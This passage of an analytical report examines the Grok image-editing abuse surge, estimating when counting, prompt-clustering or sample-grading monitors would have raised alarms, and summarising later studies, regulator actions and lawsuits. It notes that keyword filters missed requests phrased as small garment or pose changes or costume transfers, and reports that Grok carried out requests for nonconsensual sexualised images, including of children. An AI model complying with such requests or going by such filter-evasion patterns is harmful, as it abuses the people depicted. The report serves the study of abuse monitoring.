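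The "more than half" figure is probably too high for requests in general. CIR had to search by keyword because it had limited access to X's data, and a keyword search over-represents requests that resemble each other. The sample also covers only one hour, a week after the surge began, so people had already had plenty of time to copy each other.

Even so, the finding is good evidence that simple methods would have detected this trend. X only needed to recognise enough copies for the count to stand out and raise an alarm. If exact matching had caught one in ten of the requests reported for 2 January, it would still have counted about 20,000.

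Blocking is harder because a filter that catches half the requests lets the other half through. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that a list of sexual keywords would miss many requests because users often asked for a small change to a garment or a pose, or attached a second picture of a costume and asked Grok to transfer it. Such a request can look innocent without the photograph it refers to. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole conversation, including the source picture and the result, before Grok posts anything.

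CIR accepts that users will look for ways round a block, but argues that X could keep up with them. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

### When each method would have raised an alarm

The dates below are a reconstruction and the daily figures are estimates, because X hasn't published its internal alarms and the public totals each cover nine or eleven days.

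Before Musk's post, Grok averaged about 35,000 images a day. If the standard deviation of the daily count was a fifth of that, or 7,000, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would have gone off at 56,000 images. The average during the surge was nearly nine times that threshold, so the alarm would almost certainly have gone off on 31 December or 1 January.

The alarm might have come even earlier. The Center's total of 4.62 million images starts on 29 December, and the Times' total of just over 4.4 million starts on 31 December. If the Times' total was between 4.4 and 4.5 million, the difference is 60,000 to 110,000 images for each of the two days before Musk's post, compared with 13,000 to 27,000 a day in the week before that. This would put the alarm on 29 December, the day the editing feature appeared. But this is only a rough guess, because the two totals may come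 from different collections and Engadget reports that the Center's period ended a day later.

An alarm on 29 December might not have worried anyone. A company that has just released an image-editing feature expects more images.

**Counting repeated prompts.** If the 199,612 requests on 2 January arrived at a steady rate, and half of them were split equally among 50 repeated wordings, each wording would have arrived about 83 times an hour. In Bouchaud's data, 8,500 users accounted for 20,000 images, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, each wording would have reached 200 accounts, the example threshold for a new cluster given earlier, in about six hours. X would have had this alarm by 2 January at the latest, and probably on 31 December or 1 January, though nobody has published request counts for those two days.

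**Grading a sample of the images** would have given the clearest warning. About 0.5 percent of the Center's sample were sexualised images of children. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about five, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 percent. X could have graded 1,000 images on each of the feature's first days, and would then have had a warning between 29 December and 1 January, depending on when the share of sexualised images rose.

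Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks estimated a rate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream of public posts it observed on 31 December. Bouchaud collected posts on 2 January and found that 53 percent of the images contained people in minimal clothing. These are the dates on which outsiders gathered the data, and publication came later.

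| Method | Likely date of alarm | Days before the limit of 8 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a random sample | 29 December to 1 January | 7 to 10 |
| Counting images | 29 December to 1 January | 7 to 10 |
| Counting repeated prompts | 31 December to 2 January | 6 to 8 |
| Outside analysis of public posts | 31 December to 2 January | 6 to 8 |

So nearly any method would have caught this trend within a few days. It was a much easier case than most because the rise was sudden, the wording was simple and anyone could see the fault in the picture. It is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would catch a trend like the fake goodbye, in which both the prompt and the reply may look harmless.

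### What remained after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied the images Grok was still producing in the weeks after the ban. From 19 February to 27 March, they repeatedly sampled the newest replies on Grok's page, collecting about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher checked every flag and confirmed 1,526, so the model's positive predictive value was about 58 percent. The confirmed cases made up 3.05 percent of the image conversations. In 57 of them, the user presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

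The Times counted any sexualised image of a woman when it arrived at 41 percent in January, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had carried out. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

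The cases appeared throughout the five weeks rather than in a single burst. Their share was in the low single digits on most days and passed 6 percent on one. An alarm triggered by a sudden rise could easily miss this kind of abuse because it has become part of the baseline. The provider would need to grade a regular sample of images and compare the rate of abuse with a fixed standard.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth of the cases, or roughly 34 each. About 23 percent of the people in the pictures seemed to be private individuals, but the model that assigned these roles was right only 52 percent of the time.

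Engadget reports that on 15 January the Center found 29 percent of the images of children in its sample still accessible. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website.

### What regulators and courts have done

Governments reacted within days. According to Deepfake Watch, by early January India and Malaysia had opened investigations, French prosecutors had widened an existing one, and Australia's online safety regulator was looking into a doubling of reports of image-based abuse. Malaysia and Indonesia then announced temporary bans on Grok. California began an investigation on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires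 very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that it would test X and Grok using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission also hadn't reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

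Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable" (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that people who say Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs have also sued.

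xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, calls such material abhorrent and says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also sued at least three users. The first of these cases, in July, accused a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

### Would better monitoring have helped?

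Virginia alleges in its complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". No court has tested this allegation, but a good deal of evidence supports it. The fifteen groups had described the danger four months earlier. According to Vergnolle, X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Musk himself joined the trend in a post on 31 December, so it was not a secret inside the company.

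The dates also support this view. X promised action on 4 January but didn't limit the tool until 8 January. If the 4.4 million images were spread evenly over the nine days, Grok posted about two million of them from 5 to 8 January, including some 800,000 sexualised images of women. By then, X already knew most of what even a perfect monitor could have shown.

X's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but Virginia's complaint cites published instructions that put few limits on sexual content and told Grok to "assume good intent". A grader that applied those instructions might have passed many of the images.

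An alarm on 29 or 30 December could have reached X's staff before Musk's post greatly enlarged the trend. Four days of warning before 4 January could have prevented as many images as the four days of delay after it allowed, provided that someone had the authority to switch the feature off. That authority seems to have been the weak point. The August warning was enough to justify testing the feature on real photographs before launch, which would have done far less harm than finding the fault in public.

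Monitoring would probably have helped more once X had decided to act. CIR's 15-minute search shows how easily X's staff could have found new workarounds, and a count of requests per account would have identified the nine users behind a fifth of the later cases. Monitoring could also have covered Grok's separate app. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, which traces child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, but only the company's records could show how often.
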